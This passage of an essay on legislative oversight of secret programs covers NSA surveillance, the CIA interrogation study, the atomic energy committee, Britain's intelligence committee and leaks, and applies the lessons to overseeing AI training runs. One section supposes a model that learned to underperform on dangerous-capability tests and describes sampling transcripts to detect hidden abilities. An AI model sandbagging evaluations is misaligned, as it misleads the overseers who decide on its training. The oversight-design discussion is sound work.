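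The next day Hayden had to decide whether to continue the program. He gave the NSA Inspector General three reasons to continue: the legislators he had just briefed supported it, he knew its value, and the NSA's lawyers thought it legal. Eight days later Bush withdrew the authority to collect internet metadata in bulk. Legislators who had been unable to get legal advice had helped persuade Hayden to continue something that the Justice Department's lawyers had rejected. Poorly informed oversight can therefore be worse than none, because it can make officials more confident in a decision without testing it.

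Secrecy also hampered overseers inside the executive branch. The NSA's inspector general did not get access to the program until August 2002. In February 2003, the inspector general's office discovered that the agency had not reported violations of the president's order to the officials who were supposed to be told, because none of them had the clearance to read the report.

Harman could not ask for advice until Bush publicly confirmed that the program existed. After nearly three years of official briefings, a phone call to a former CIA general counsel gave her what she called the "first inkling" that the program did not comply with FISA.

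In a letter to Bush on January 4, 2006, Harman (2006) complained that members of the Gang of Eight could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. She also argued that the restricted briefings were illegal, because the law allowed Gang of Eight notice only for covert actions, and the NSA program collected intelligence. Two weeks later, Congressional Research Service specialist Cumming (2006) largely agreed, concluding in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed* that limiting notice of an intelligence collection program in this way "would appear to be inconsistent with the law", apart from a possible exception to protect sources and methods.

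The administration relied on that exception and on custom, according to the Belfer Center memo. CBS News' *Key Dem* quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying Congress had been "briefed appropriately".

The full committees got their first briefing on May 17, 2006, the day before Hayden's confirmation hearing to lead the CIA. Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given* reports that Roberts said his committee could not have met its responsibilities at the hearing without the briefing. Senator Evan Bayh, a Democrat on the committee, was less certain afterward, telling USA Today, "One of the problems is you never know what you don't know."

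### What the CIA told the committee

Between 2002 and 2009 the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad and used brutal interrogation methods, including waterboarding. For the first four years, it gave the details only to the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

Even those two senators waited a long time for important documents. In June 2004 they and their staff directors received a CIA inspector general's review that covered the waterboarding of three detainees, with an August 2002 Justice Department legal opinion attached. This chronology comes from a committee history quoted in emptywheel's *Rockefeller to Politico Read the Damn SSCI Narrative Already* (2009). Rockefeller has repeatedly said that officials did not give him critical information. In 2009 Pelosi accused the CIA of misleading her about waterboarding at a 2002 briefing, but the agency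 disputed this.

The CIA also misreported what legislators thought. It told Justice Department lawyers that no senator who knew of the program had objected, although several had written letters of concern, according to Roll Call's *Feinstein Unveils CIA Torture Report* (2014).

On September 6, 2006, Hayden, by then the CIA's director, briefed the full Senate committee on the methods for the first time. Bush revealed the secret prisons to the public later that day. In her Senate speech *Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, Feinstein (2014) recalled that Hayden had mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented all the techniques as minimally harmful.

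The committee learned from the *New York Times* in December 2007 that CIA officers had destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. The officers destroyed the tapes in 2005, shortly after the agency's lawyers raised concerns that Congress might find out about them. Hayden testified that the CIA would have handed over the tapes if the committee had asked, but the committee had not known they existed.

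### Six million pages

Hayden offered the committee the CIA's internal cables about the interrogations, which he called a "more than adequate representation" of the tapes. Rockefeller, now the chairman, and Kit Bond, the vice chairman, each assigned two staff members to read them. Rockefeller assigned Daniel Jones, a former FBI analyst, and Alissa Starzak, a former CIA lawyer, according to the South China Morning Post's *Seven years and millions documents behind CIA report*.

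The four reviewers finished by early 2009. The cables described brutal, round-the-clock interrogations, very different from what Hayden had described in his testimony. The reviewers had learned more from these files than the committee had from years of briefings.

In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole program. It expected the investigation to take a year, but staff spent until late 2012 going through more than 6.3 million pages of cables, emails, chat messages and other records, and the committee did not publish a summary until December 2014. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) names Jones as the leader, credits three others with integral roles, and thanks fifteen more staff members for helping. The full study runs to more than 6,700 pages, most of which were still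 secret when the summary came out. CNN's *CIA Torture Report Fast Facts* puts the cost at $40 million.

Feinstein, who had become chairman in 2009, said that the staff examined 20 cases the CIA had cited as successes of its interrogation methods and found that none supported the claim. In each case, the government already had the information from elsewhere, the detainee's information had played no part in the success, or the supposed plot had posed no real threat. CIA officers had often questioned the program's effectiveness in internal messages, but the agency did not share those doubts with outsiders. The study also found that the CIA had given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department, Congress and its own inspector general.

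The investigation had weaknesses. Republicans withdrew from it in 2009, after the attorney general widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations, and the committee approved the study by only 9 votes to 6. Because of the criminal inquiry, the CIA would not instruct employees to talk to the committee, so the staff used records of earlier interviews by the agency's inspector general and historians. New interviews might have changed the committee's view of why officials acted as they did. They would have mattered less to the finding that the CIA's public and private accounts differed, because the staff could check that by comparing documents.

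The committee also depended on the agency it was investigating. The CIA insisted that staff read the files in a building it leased instead of in the committee's own offices. Feinstein accused the agency of blocking access to damaging records and breaking into the committee's computer network to see what the staff had found. The CIA's director, John Brennan, apologized in 2014 for inappropriate behavior by his employees (TechYes, 2014). When overseers work on computers owned by the people they oversee, those people can find out what they will be asked.

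### Wyden's question

Better access does not always solve the problem, because some overseers know the facts but cannot discuss them. From May 2006, the NSA collected Americans' telephone records in bulk under secret court orders. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, knew about this and thought the public would be angry to learn how the government was interpreting the law. He could warn people that a secret interpretation existed, but he could not tell them what it was.

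In March 2013, at a public hearing, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent the question a day ahead and afterward gave Clapper's office a chance to correct the answer, but no public correction followed. Anyone in the room who had seen the classified orders could tell that the answer was false but could not say so. Snowden's leaks revealed the program in June, and Clapper later conceded that his answer had been "clearly erroneous".

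President Barack Obama then said that "every member of Congress has been briefed on this program". Senator Susan Collins was among those who said nobody had ever briefed them, according to WVTF's *What Did Congress Really Know About NSA Tracking?* (2013). Representative Peter King replied that members could have had a briefing whenever they wanted. The White House listed 13 briefings since 2009 on the law behind the phone program, most of them for the intelligence and judiciary committees, according to WABE's copy of the same report. Being able to request a briefing does not help members much if they have no reason to suspect that they are missing anything.

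Some officials understood that a briefing could also keep critics quiet. When the Bush administration agreed to brief the full committees in 2006, a senior Republican aide said of the members, "When they know about it, they are obligated to be quiet," as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (2006). A legislator who could speculate freely about press reports might have to speak more carefully about them after an official confirmed them.

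### Who may read the files

Members of Congress may see classified information because of the office they hold, but their aides need clearances. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) sets out the rules as they stood in May 2026:

| Employer | Limit on cleared aides | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | Two | No access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) |
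| Senator | Two, plus one visiting fellow or detailee and one system administrator | One more for senators on certain committees; party leaders can waive the limits |
| House or Senate committee | No fixed number given | The chair decides which jobs need clearances and makes the requests |

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) includes much of the most sensitive intelligence. An aide shared between a House committee and a representative's own office cannot read SCI because the aide counts as personal staff. One aide in each Senate office may hold a Top Secret clearance with SCI access, according to Roll Call's *In wake of Pentagon leak antiquated staff clearance system looks hard to change* (2023). Congressional leaders agreed to limits of this kind with executive officials in the late 1970s. Representative Sara Jacobs complained that the limits made it harder for Congress to deal with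 cyber threats, among other subjects.

There is little public information about how many people hold these clearances. The limits would allow 870 cleared aides in the offices of the 435 voting representatives and 200 in senators' offices, excluding exceptions, but members need not fill every place. ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) describes congressional staff as a tiny fraction of 1 percent of cleared government employees and contractors, and says most cleared congressional staff work for committees.

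When representatives from outside the House Intelligence Committee ask to see its files, the committee decides whether they may take notes or bring aides, and it can exclude even aides with clearances. It may also restrict access at the executive branch's request. The House Armed Services Committee allows wider access. Its rules provide for access by any House member who asks, has the right clearance and has a need to know.

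A clearance is evidence that a person is trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether they understand the material. A representative with two places to fill might sensibly choose a defense specialist and a lawyer, leaving nobody who can evaluate an AI test. Jones, a former FBI analyst, and Starzak, a lawyer, had good backgrounds for reading CIA cables, but people with those backgrounds would struggle to tell whether engineers had measured a model's hacking ability properly.

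Congress could get technical help from O'Keefe's proposed AI research office or from its existing support agencies, such as the Government Accountability Office, where some jobs already require clearances. A resolution before the House would exempt certain military employees who already hold Defense Department clearances from the two-person limit. This might bring in a few more specialists, though they would still belong to the armed forces they helped oversee.

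### Why the committee learned more from the cables

The interrogation program makes a useful comparison because the same committee received two very different accounts of the same events from the CIA. Hayden prepared the briefing for senators, whereas CIA officers wrote the cables for one another during the interrogations and so had less reason to make the program look mild.

By the time the full investigation began, Obama had also ended the program, and a new CIA director, Leon Panetta, had agreed to provide access. The agency had less to lose by opening its files than in 2004. To get the same access to a program still in progress, a committee would need a legal right to it and a way to find out which records exist. The senators would have learned about the videotapes from an index of files.

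The study's staff also had time to follow a claim from a speech to a briefing paper to the original cable, which nobody can do during a slide presentation. But the committee voted to start the full investigation after the program had ended, too late to affect it. The first reading of the cables is a better guide to what overseers might manage while a decision is still open. It needed four people and was enough to show that something was badly wrong.

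The right to consult would probably have done the most good for the least risk. Harman needed one conversation with a lawyer, and Rockefeller specified in his letter which kinds of advice he lacked. Letting each briefed legislator bring a lawyer and a technical adviser would have added perhaps eight people to a Gang of Four briefing. Hayden had explained the program to 80 or 90 NSA employees soon after it began, so eight more cleared people would not have greatly increased the risk of a leak.

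### When the developers are unsure too

Keyholders who approve AI training runs would often face a harder problem than the senators did. The CIA's officers knew what they had done to detainees, but an AI developer may disclose everything and still not know what its test results mean. This is the inner box of the double black box that Deeks describes.

Suppose a developer wants to train a large model and reports that a smaller version failed all 100 attempts at a dangerous hacking task. This result doesn't rule out that the smaller model can sometimes succeed. If each attempt is independent and the model succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 3 percent of the time would fail all 100 attempts about 5 percent of the time, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. An attacker who ran such a model 10,000 times could expect about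 300 successes.

The 100 failures also would not show why the model failed. It might lack the ability, the testers might have given it poor instructions, or it might have learned to underperform on tests. The larger model might also succeed where the smaller one could not. The developer's own researchers could reasonably disagree about all of this.

More documents would help overseers learn what the developer knows, but not what nobody yet understands. The documents could still show whether the developer had reported its uncertainty honestly. If a researcher wrote in an internal message that the hacking test was too easy to fail, and the request to the keyholders described the result as conclusive, a lawyer or former FBI analyst could spot the difference. The Senate's staff found a similar gap between CIA officers' private doubts and the agency's official claims.

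Overseers with technical staff could also check test transcripts by reading a random sample. Say a developer has 20,000 transcripts, and 1 percent of them contain signs that the model was hiding its abilities. By the same formula, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5 percent chance of including none of those transcripts. Four people reading 25 transcripts a day each would need three days. The overseers would have to draw the sample themselves, and the method would fail if the readers could not recognize the signs.

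They should also rerun some tests with their own instructions, on computers that the developer cannot search. Copying dangerous transcripts to several offices would create new risks, so it would be safer to keep them at a secure site run by neither the developer nor the keyholders. Work should begin while the developer is planning the run, because staff who first see the evidence on the day of the request will have to rely on the developer's summary.

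The form on which overseers record their views should let them support a decision, object to it, or say that the evidence does not allow a judgment. Rockefeller gave the third answer in 2003, but officials had no duty to do anything with it. Keyholders should have to attach any such answer and the overseer's reasons to their decision, and should not be allowed to cite that answer or an overseer's silence as support.

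## Do overseers stay independent of those they watch?

Overseers who understand a program may still not want to challenge it. Critics call this capture, meaning that overseers have come to serve the interests of those they are meant to check. But the word covers several problems. Legislators may share an agency's goals, neglect the agency because voters don't reward them for watching it, or go easy on it because a president of their own party runs it. These problems may need different remedies, since replacing long-serving members might reduce sympathy with an agency but would do little about party loyalty.

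### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The closest precedent for legislators overseeing a hazardous technology is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977. After the atomic bombings of Japan, Congress put nuclear technology under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the committee to oversee the agency. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party.

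The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, members insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending. All atomic energy bills went to the committee, and it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could write legislation. It averaged about 20 staff, when the law allowed most committees ten (four professionals and six clerks). From 1951, the commission also had to submit certain plans to the committee for 30 days, during which members could block them. The Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision would presumably rule out that veto today.

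The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was much better informed than the rest of Congress. After 18 years on the Armed Services Committee, Senator Stuart Symington did not know how many atomic weapons the United States had or where they were. He found out only after joining the joint committee in 1971.

Admirers credit the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, saving the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* from hostile admirals, and almost all the progress in civilian nuclear power. In each case the committee promoted nuclear technology, and the list includes no project that it stopped for being too dangerous.

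Green and Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission". Members pressed a cautious commission to expand its programs, disregarded budget ceilings and defended the commission against the House Appropriations Committee. Balance between parties and regions didn't keep the committee independent, because members on all sides wanted more nuclear power.

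The committee's members could, however, stand up to the commission's leaders. When its chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information in the 1950s, Senator Clinton Anderson led a bitter fight against him. Strauss declined another term, and the committee approved his successor only after the nominee gave assurances that he shared its view of how to run the agency. Judged by how often it quarreled with officials, the committee would have seemed highly independent, but its members rarely questioned the purpose they shared with the commission's leaders.

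Members also helped make the decisions they were supposed to review. Representative Craig Hosmer complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policy matters belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had so much influence within the committee that Symington was shocked when he arrived a decade later.

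Few other legislators knew enough to object. They usually received a single bill that both halves of the committee had already agreed on. In 1974 many members of Congress felt inadequately informed about the subject, according to a White House file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, and the committee itself backed a bill requiring it to send them annual reports.

By 1974, safety groups were complaining that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress replaced the commission that year with separate agencies for regulation and energy research. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had begun to disagree about nuclear power, and other committees were taking over parts of its work. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the next year. The US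 Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* provisions now require officials to keep every committee with jurisdiction "fully and currently informed".

In 2004, the 9/11 Commission nevertheless suggested the joint committee as a model for overseeing intelligence. A senior Republican Senate aide disagreed, saying in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) that the old committee "wasn't really that effective" and a joint intelligence committee would weaken oversight.

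A committee on AI compute could easily repeat this history. It would attract legislators who think AI is important, and many of them would want their country to have more of it. Congress could at least have one committee promote the AI industry and another review keyholders.

### Why voters don't reward oversight

Members of the intelligence committees have less reason to be enthusiastic about their work. *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, by the political scientist Amy Zegart, draws on interviews with more than 80 current and former officials, legislators and staff. She also counted the hearings that 15 congressional committees held in five selected years from 1985 to 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest in every year but one.

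| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees in the same chamber |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77, Oversight 91, Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills considered per year, Senate, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118, Banking 161, Commerce 241 |
| Members serving ten years or more, Senate, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%, Banking 31% |
| Members serving ten years or more, House, same period | 5% | Banking 23%, Armed Services 32% |

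Zegart attributes this to legislators spending their time on work that helps them win reelection. A senator from Iowa learns about farming because farmers there supply information and votes, but no state depends on intelligence in the same way. Hayden, the former CIA director, observed that nobody "gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on the intelligence committee. In 1987, 11 of the Senate committee's 15 members also held top leadership posts in the chamber, but twenty years later only 5 of 15 did.

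Few members of Congress come to intelligence oversight with relevant experience. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked for an intelligence agency, while at least a third of armed services committee members have typically served in the military. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. One staff member estimated that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material.

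Term limits make this worse. The House has limited service on its intelligence committee to four two-year terms since 1977, while the Senate dropped its own limit in 2005. In one Congress in the 1990s, 11 of the House committee's 19 members were new. Many people say the limits were meant to stop members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart is skeptical because Congress does not apply the same reasoning to the armed services committees. She thinks the limits mainly let members move to committees that do more for their constituents.

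The intelligence committees also lack full control over money, because they authorize programs but appropriations committees decide how much to spend. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted twice to end a satellite program whose cost had reportedly risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, but the appropriators overruled it. According to Senator Kit Bond, the Senate's defense appropriators usually took about twenty minutes to review the whole intelligence bill.

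Zegart's figures are better evidence of inexperience than of poor oversight. She acknowledges that hearing counts miss informal contacts, and that officials may drop a bad idea because they fear a hearing. The figures for long service also partly reflect the rules, since an eight-year limit makes ten years of service unlikely even for members who want to stay. A better test would compare the Senate committee's work before and after it dropped the limit, but the hearing counts end in 2005.

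A former CIA officer who worked with the committees and retired in 2019 is more positive, writing in Just Security's *Rep. Jordan’s Dangerous New Panel is Nothing Like the Church Committee* that members, with few exceptions, acted responsibly behind closed doors. But the officer also recalled that the CIA sometimes got more support than it had requested, which suggests that some members sympathized with the agency.

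CNAS (2019) notes that reviews of the committees generally recommend giving them more budget authority, staff and access. These changes would help members who already want to do oversight, but would not give the others a reason to start. Legislators overseeing AI compute might have more to gain in their own districts, because some districts have data centers or chip factories. But the companies that own these facilities would mostly reward legislators for getting training runs approved.

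### When the president belongs to the same party

Zegart argued that party control matters less than these incentives and predicted that oversight would not improve much under President Obama. Smith's research on the Cold War suggests otherwise, since presidents started fewer CIA operations when the opposing party controlled Congress. Both could be right if a change of party has more effect on which subjects legislators investigate than on how much routine work they do.

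A committee loyal to the president can still challenge the agencies it oversees. In 2018, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, the House Intelligence Committee's chairman, Devin Nunes, and his Republican colleagues publicly demanded information about the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Intelligence “Oversight” or Forbidden Intrusion* (2018). They were challenging the agencies in a way that could help the president. When Democrats won the House that November, Daniel Schuman of the advocacy group Demand Progress still called the committee "broken" and wanted other committees to have more say (Common Dreams, 2018).

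Legislators sometimes challenge an administration of their own party. Senate Democrats kept investigating CIA interrogations despite years of conflict with the agency under Obama, although the interrogation program was his Republican predecessor's.

Republicans again controlled both chambers and the White House in 2025 and 2026, and Congress gave the intelligence agencies little scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026). An opinion essay, The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, lists several occasions in mid-2026 when its author thought Congress should have acted:

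- Congress let Section 702, a major legal authority for foreign surveillance, expire on June 14, after President Trump tied its renewal to a voter-ID bill.
- Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security background, acting director of national intelligence without a Senate hearing.
- The administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos model from the NSA, whose analysts had been using it to find weaknesses in classified networks.

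Senior Republican senators objected to the surveillance lapse, but their complaints had not led to action by the time the essay appeared. Failing to renew a law is different from failing to oversee an agency, so the lapse is weak evidence about oversight. It does help to separate party loyalty from sympathy with the agencies, because the agencies lost a tool they valued.

Party members did not always vote together either. In March 2026, five Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, including its chairman, joined Democrats in voting to subpoena Attorney General Pam Bondi, Talking Points Memo reported.

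Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. Curlee (2026) argues in *After Good Faith* that the new Congress should demand answers about an "assault on the intelligence community". Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, said House Democrats would investigate retaliatory firings, low morale, and cuts that had removed hundreds of officers. He also saw evidence that analysts were "hesitant to write on topics that they think might be controversial", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Senate Democrats would control confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Democrats’ midterm sweep puts CISA cuts, intelligence disputes under scrutiny*.

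More hearings in 2027 would show that party rivalry motivates overseers, but not that they are independent. Better evidence of independence would be Republicans joining requests for documents, or Democrats continuing an inquiry that had begun to embarrass their own party. If Zegart is right about electoral reward, inquiries into the firings will multiply, but members will read no more files and spend no more time on secret budgets than before. Overseers' independence will be tested most the next time one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

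### Britain's committee and the Cabinet Office

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has a more practical problem because it has depended on a department it oversees for its staff and money. The committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each house then appoints its own members, according to the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*.

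Members of the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee elect their own chair, which gives them some protection. In 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling as chair, but Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won with his own vote and those of the opposition members. The government removed Lewis from the parliamentary party for several months, but he remained chair until 2024.

The prime minister must also approve each report before the committee can publish it. A report on Russian influence in British politics was due in March 2019 but did not appear until after that December's general election. The Institute for Government says the delay seemed to be about the committee's conclusions rather than the protection of secrets.

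The Intelligence and Security Committee's staff worked for the Cabinet Office, a central department that includes some of the bodies the committee oversees. Julian Lewis, the committee's former chairman, described this as a conflict of interest in a speech published on his website, because people in the department controlled the careers of staff who were supposed to scrutinize parts of it. The government had agreed in 2013 that the committee should move out of the department, with safeguards in the meantime. In May 2025 the committee said those safeguards had been "comprehensively dismantled" and warned that it could not keep operating without more resources.

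The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (December 2025) reports an agreed budget of £1.84 million, enough for about 15 full-time staff. For 2024–25 the Cabinet Office cut the budget by 23 percent, to £1.425 million, and the staff by 40 percent, to nine. Meanwhile, the organizations the committee oversees were spending about £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The deputy prime minister had approved 15 temporary extra posts shortly before the 2024 election, but officials did not act on the decision before Parliament dissolved.

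These figures come from one side of the dispute, but ministers have largely accepted the need for more money. The committee met the prime minister in July 2025 for the first time in over ten years, and by December it was recruiting. In a February reply, the minister Darren Jones said the government had increased the budget and was considering whether somebody else should employ the staff (Lewis, 2026, *Cabinet Office*). Jones also maintained that the committee was "strongly independent of Government".

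The committee's reports give that claim some support. In 2023, while complaining about its own resources, the committee also called the resources Britain devoted to the threat from China "completely inadequate". Dependence on the Cabinet Office seems to have limited how much the committee could do more than it softened what members were willing to say.

The arrangement became more awkward in 2026, when the House of Commons demanded documents about Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington. The committee had to decide which passages the government could withhold to protect national security or foreign relations. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) announced in March that it had approved one redaction. In November Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's most senior civil servant, told the committee's chairman that the department was preparing more documents and might refer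 some to the committee. The committee was judging the department's claims of secrecy before the two had settled who should employ the committee's staff.

### Remedies and their evidence

The British dispute is good evidence for separate funding, since officials cut their overseer's staff by 40 percent without having to justify interfering in any particular inquiry. But separate funding does not guarantee skepticism. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hired its own staff and set their pay, yet the staff seemed closely allied with the Navy's supporters of nuclear submarines. Overseers of AI compute should not be funded by fees from approved training runs, because they would lose money whenever keyholders refused one. Congress could instead set their budget several years ahead.

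Minority rights are more useful against party loyalty. Rapallo's *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* identifies rules that let minority members invite their own hearing witnesses and propose subpoenas for people or documents. A proposal can succeed if a few majority members defect, as five did over Bondi. But a majority can weaken these protections. According to Bloomberg Law's *Congress' Subpoena and Oversight Changes Merit Businesses' Review*, most Senate chairs need either the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. The Senate's homeland security committee, however, voted to let its chair act alone.

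Smith found steadier presidential restraint after the 1975 reforms, which is the best evidence for giving the minority party information. A law on AI compute could therefore let the senior minority member read any keyholder's file without the chair's permission. Such access would not have helped much with atomic energy, where both parties wanted the same thing.

The evidence that rotation keeps overseers independent is weak. Atomic energy overseers could serve indefinitely and became powerful, expert and sympathetic to the industry. House intelligence overseers must leave after eight years, often just as they are becoming useful, and nobody has shown that this makes them more skeptical. Staggered terms would at least avoid replacing most of a committee at once. If a nine-member committee replaced three members every two years, each would serve six years, and six would have at least two years'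 experience whenever new members joined.

Outside review has some historical support, because many of the joint committee's most effective critics were outsiders or newcomers. They took almost thirty years to prevail, partly because few of them could see the secret material. Congress has never given its own auditors, the Government Accountability Office, a strong role in overseeing intelligence. For more than forty years, the office could not audit the CIA, and a 2010 measure left the director of national intelligence to decide its role. When Zegart wrote, 73 of the office's employees had clearances for the most sensitive intelligence.

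Reviewers could examine a random sample of approved and refused AI compute runs each year, recording their own judgments before seeing the overseers' decisions. If they repeatedly objected to runs the overseers had accepted, Congress would have a warning that did not depend on party rivalry or a public scandal. The reviewers would need clearances and technical skill, and should not be hoping for jobs at the companies whose runs they reviewed.

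## Do legislators and their staff leak?

Every lawyer, auditor or technical adviser who helps Congress read secret files is one more person who could leak them. Officials often cite this risk as a reason for telling legislators very little. After the *Washington Post* revealed that President Reagan had authorized covert action against Panama's leader, Manuel Noriega, a senior White House aide told *Time*, "This incident proves you can't tell Congress anything without it leaking."

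The Senate Intelligence Committee's two leaders, one from each party, replied that reporters had questioned them about the operation before the committee received its briefing. They accused the administration of leaking the story to make the committee look unreliable. The newspaper's editors said they had used sources in both branches.

### What the counts can show

In the best-known count, the Senate Intelligence Committee found 147 disclosures of classified information in eight leading newspapers during the first half of 1986 and attributed only 9 percent of them, or about 13, to Congress. The law professor David Pozen notes in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that the committee never published the study. Outsiders therefore can't check how it identified anonymous sources or treated stories with sources in both branches. As part of Congress, the committee also had an interest in attributing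 few leaks to it.

Even an accurate count of leaks would not show whether a typical legislator is more likely to leak than a typical official, because many more officials know secrets. If legislators and their aides made up 1 percent of the people who knew the secrets in the study, their 9 percent of the leaks would make each of them nearly ten times as likely to leak as an official. If they made up 20 percent, each would be less than half as likely.

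Official records are worse evidence. Under Reagan, agencies were supposed to report every deliberate leak to a central security office. Its director had heard of only six in three years, according to *Data Security Chief Cites Six Leaks in Three Years*, although a government study had called leaks a daily occurrence. Investigators also rarely find the source. The Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (2010) reports about as many suspects in five years as there were leaks in a few weeks at the 1986 rate.

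In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42 percent of respondents admitted that they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press. Pozen points out that the sample included only a few legislators, although Time presented the result as a finding about White House officials and members of Congress. The survey also did not ask specifically about classified information.

In *Congress's Right to Counsel in Intelligence Oversight* (2011), the law professor Kathleen Clark compiled a history of known congressional disclosures and concluded that members are a greater danger to secrecy than their staff. Pozen considers this the most careful study of the subject, though it relies on anecdotes, and says it suggests that Congress leaks far less often than the executive branch. If Clark is right, briefing a senator but not the senator's lawyer excludes the person who poses less risk to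 secrecy.

### Members, aides and lost seats

Some legislators have faced consequences for leaking, or for being accused of it. Senator Patrick Leahy had to leave the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 over a leak about the Iran-Contra affair, according to StrategyPage's *Selective Secrets* (2006). Fox News' *Congressional Leaks* reports that Representative Robert Torricelli nearly lost his seat on the House Intelligence Committee in 1995 after critics accused him of improperly releasing information about the CIA in Guatemala.

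Representative George Brown resigned from the House committee in 1987, when the Reagan administration criticized him for talking publicly about military satellites. Brown said he had discussed the same subjects without trouble before he joined. His case may only show that officials hold committee members to a stricter standard, though a list of incidents might count it as a leak.

A leak can also help the people under investigation. According to Time, several versions of the Senate committee's Iran-Contra findings leaked early, and Dave Durenberger, a Republican, slipped the findings to Reagan. Overseers of AI compute might similarly help a company by warning it what they planned to ask.

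The clearest criminal case against a staff member is that of James Wolfe, who was responsible for preventing leaks as the Senate committee's director of security for three decades. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced to Prison Term on False Statements Charge* reports that he pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with a reporter and was sentenced to two months in prison. The Washington Examiner's *Former Senate Intel aide accused of passing info to ‘young, female reporters’* reports that the charge concerned encrypted messages in which he told the reporter about a committee subpoena. Wolfe maintained at his sentencing that he had not compromised classified information, and he did not plead guilty to leaking any.

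### Why officials leak, and why presidents let them

Pozen counted only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them under President Obama. The usual explanation for so few prosecutions is that leakers are hard to catch and that a trial might reveal more secrets. Pozen thinks the executive branch also tolerates leaks because it benefits from them.

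Senior officials leak more than junior ones, since they know reporters and have policies to defend. A president's aides may plant a story to test an idea or to send another government a message without taking responsibility for it. This works only if readers think the source may have acted without permission. If the government caught everyone who leaked without permission, readers would know that the remaining anonymous stories were official. Leaks also calm critics who think the government keeps too much secret, and they let agencies communicate despite the barriers classification puts between them.

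In a reply to Pozen, Sagar (2013) argued that Pozen underestimated the legal and technical difficulty of stopping leaks and the political pressure on elected leaders not to try too hard.

The Trump administration has recently been much less tolerant of leaks. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Pentagon's top military planner. Sylvia had failed four polygraph tests and admitted giving reporters classified information about Ukraine and Iran, according to an internal report described in *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026). The same month, prosecutors charged a CIA contractor's employee with passing on the contents of at least five CIA reports (Gosztola, 2026, *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*).

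These cases weaken the argument that a secret is safe as long as it stays inside the executive branch. But we can't use them to estimate how often legislators leak. Legislators don't take polygraphs to keep their seats, so a crackdown of this kind will mostly catch officials.

### Six pages on a night train

Overseers can also endanger secrets by gathering them in one document, even if nobody talks to a reporter. In 1952, staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to show that the Atomic Energy Commission had held back the hydrogen bomb. William Borden, the chief of staff, had his team assemble minutes, reports and even secret patent applications into a 91-page history. Wellerstein (2019) notes in *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* that security policy discouraged putting so many secrets together. The history's writers boasted in the introduction that, as far as they knew, "no similar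 document is in existence".

The staff asked John Wheeler, a physicist who ran a hydrogen bomb project at Princeton, to check six especially sensitive pages of a history. An armed guard would have had to deliver the full history, which was Top Secret, but the staff could send the extract by registered mail because it was only Secret.

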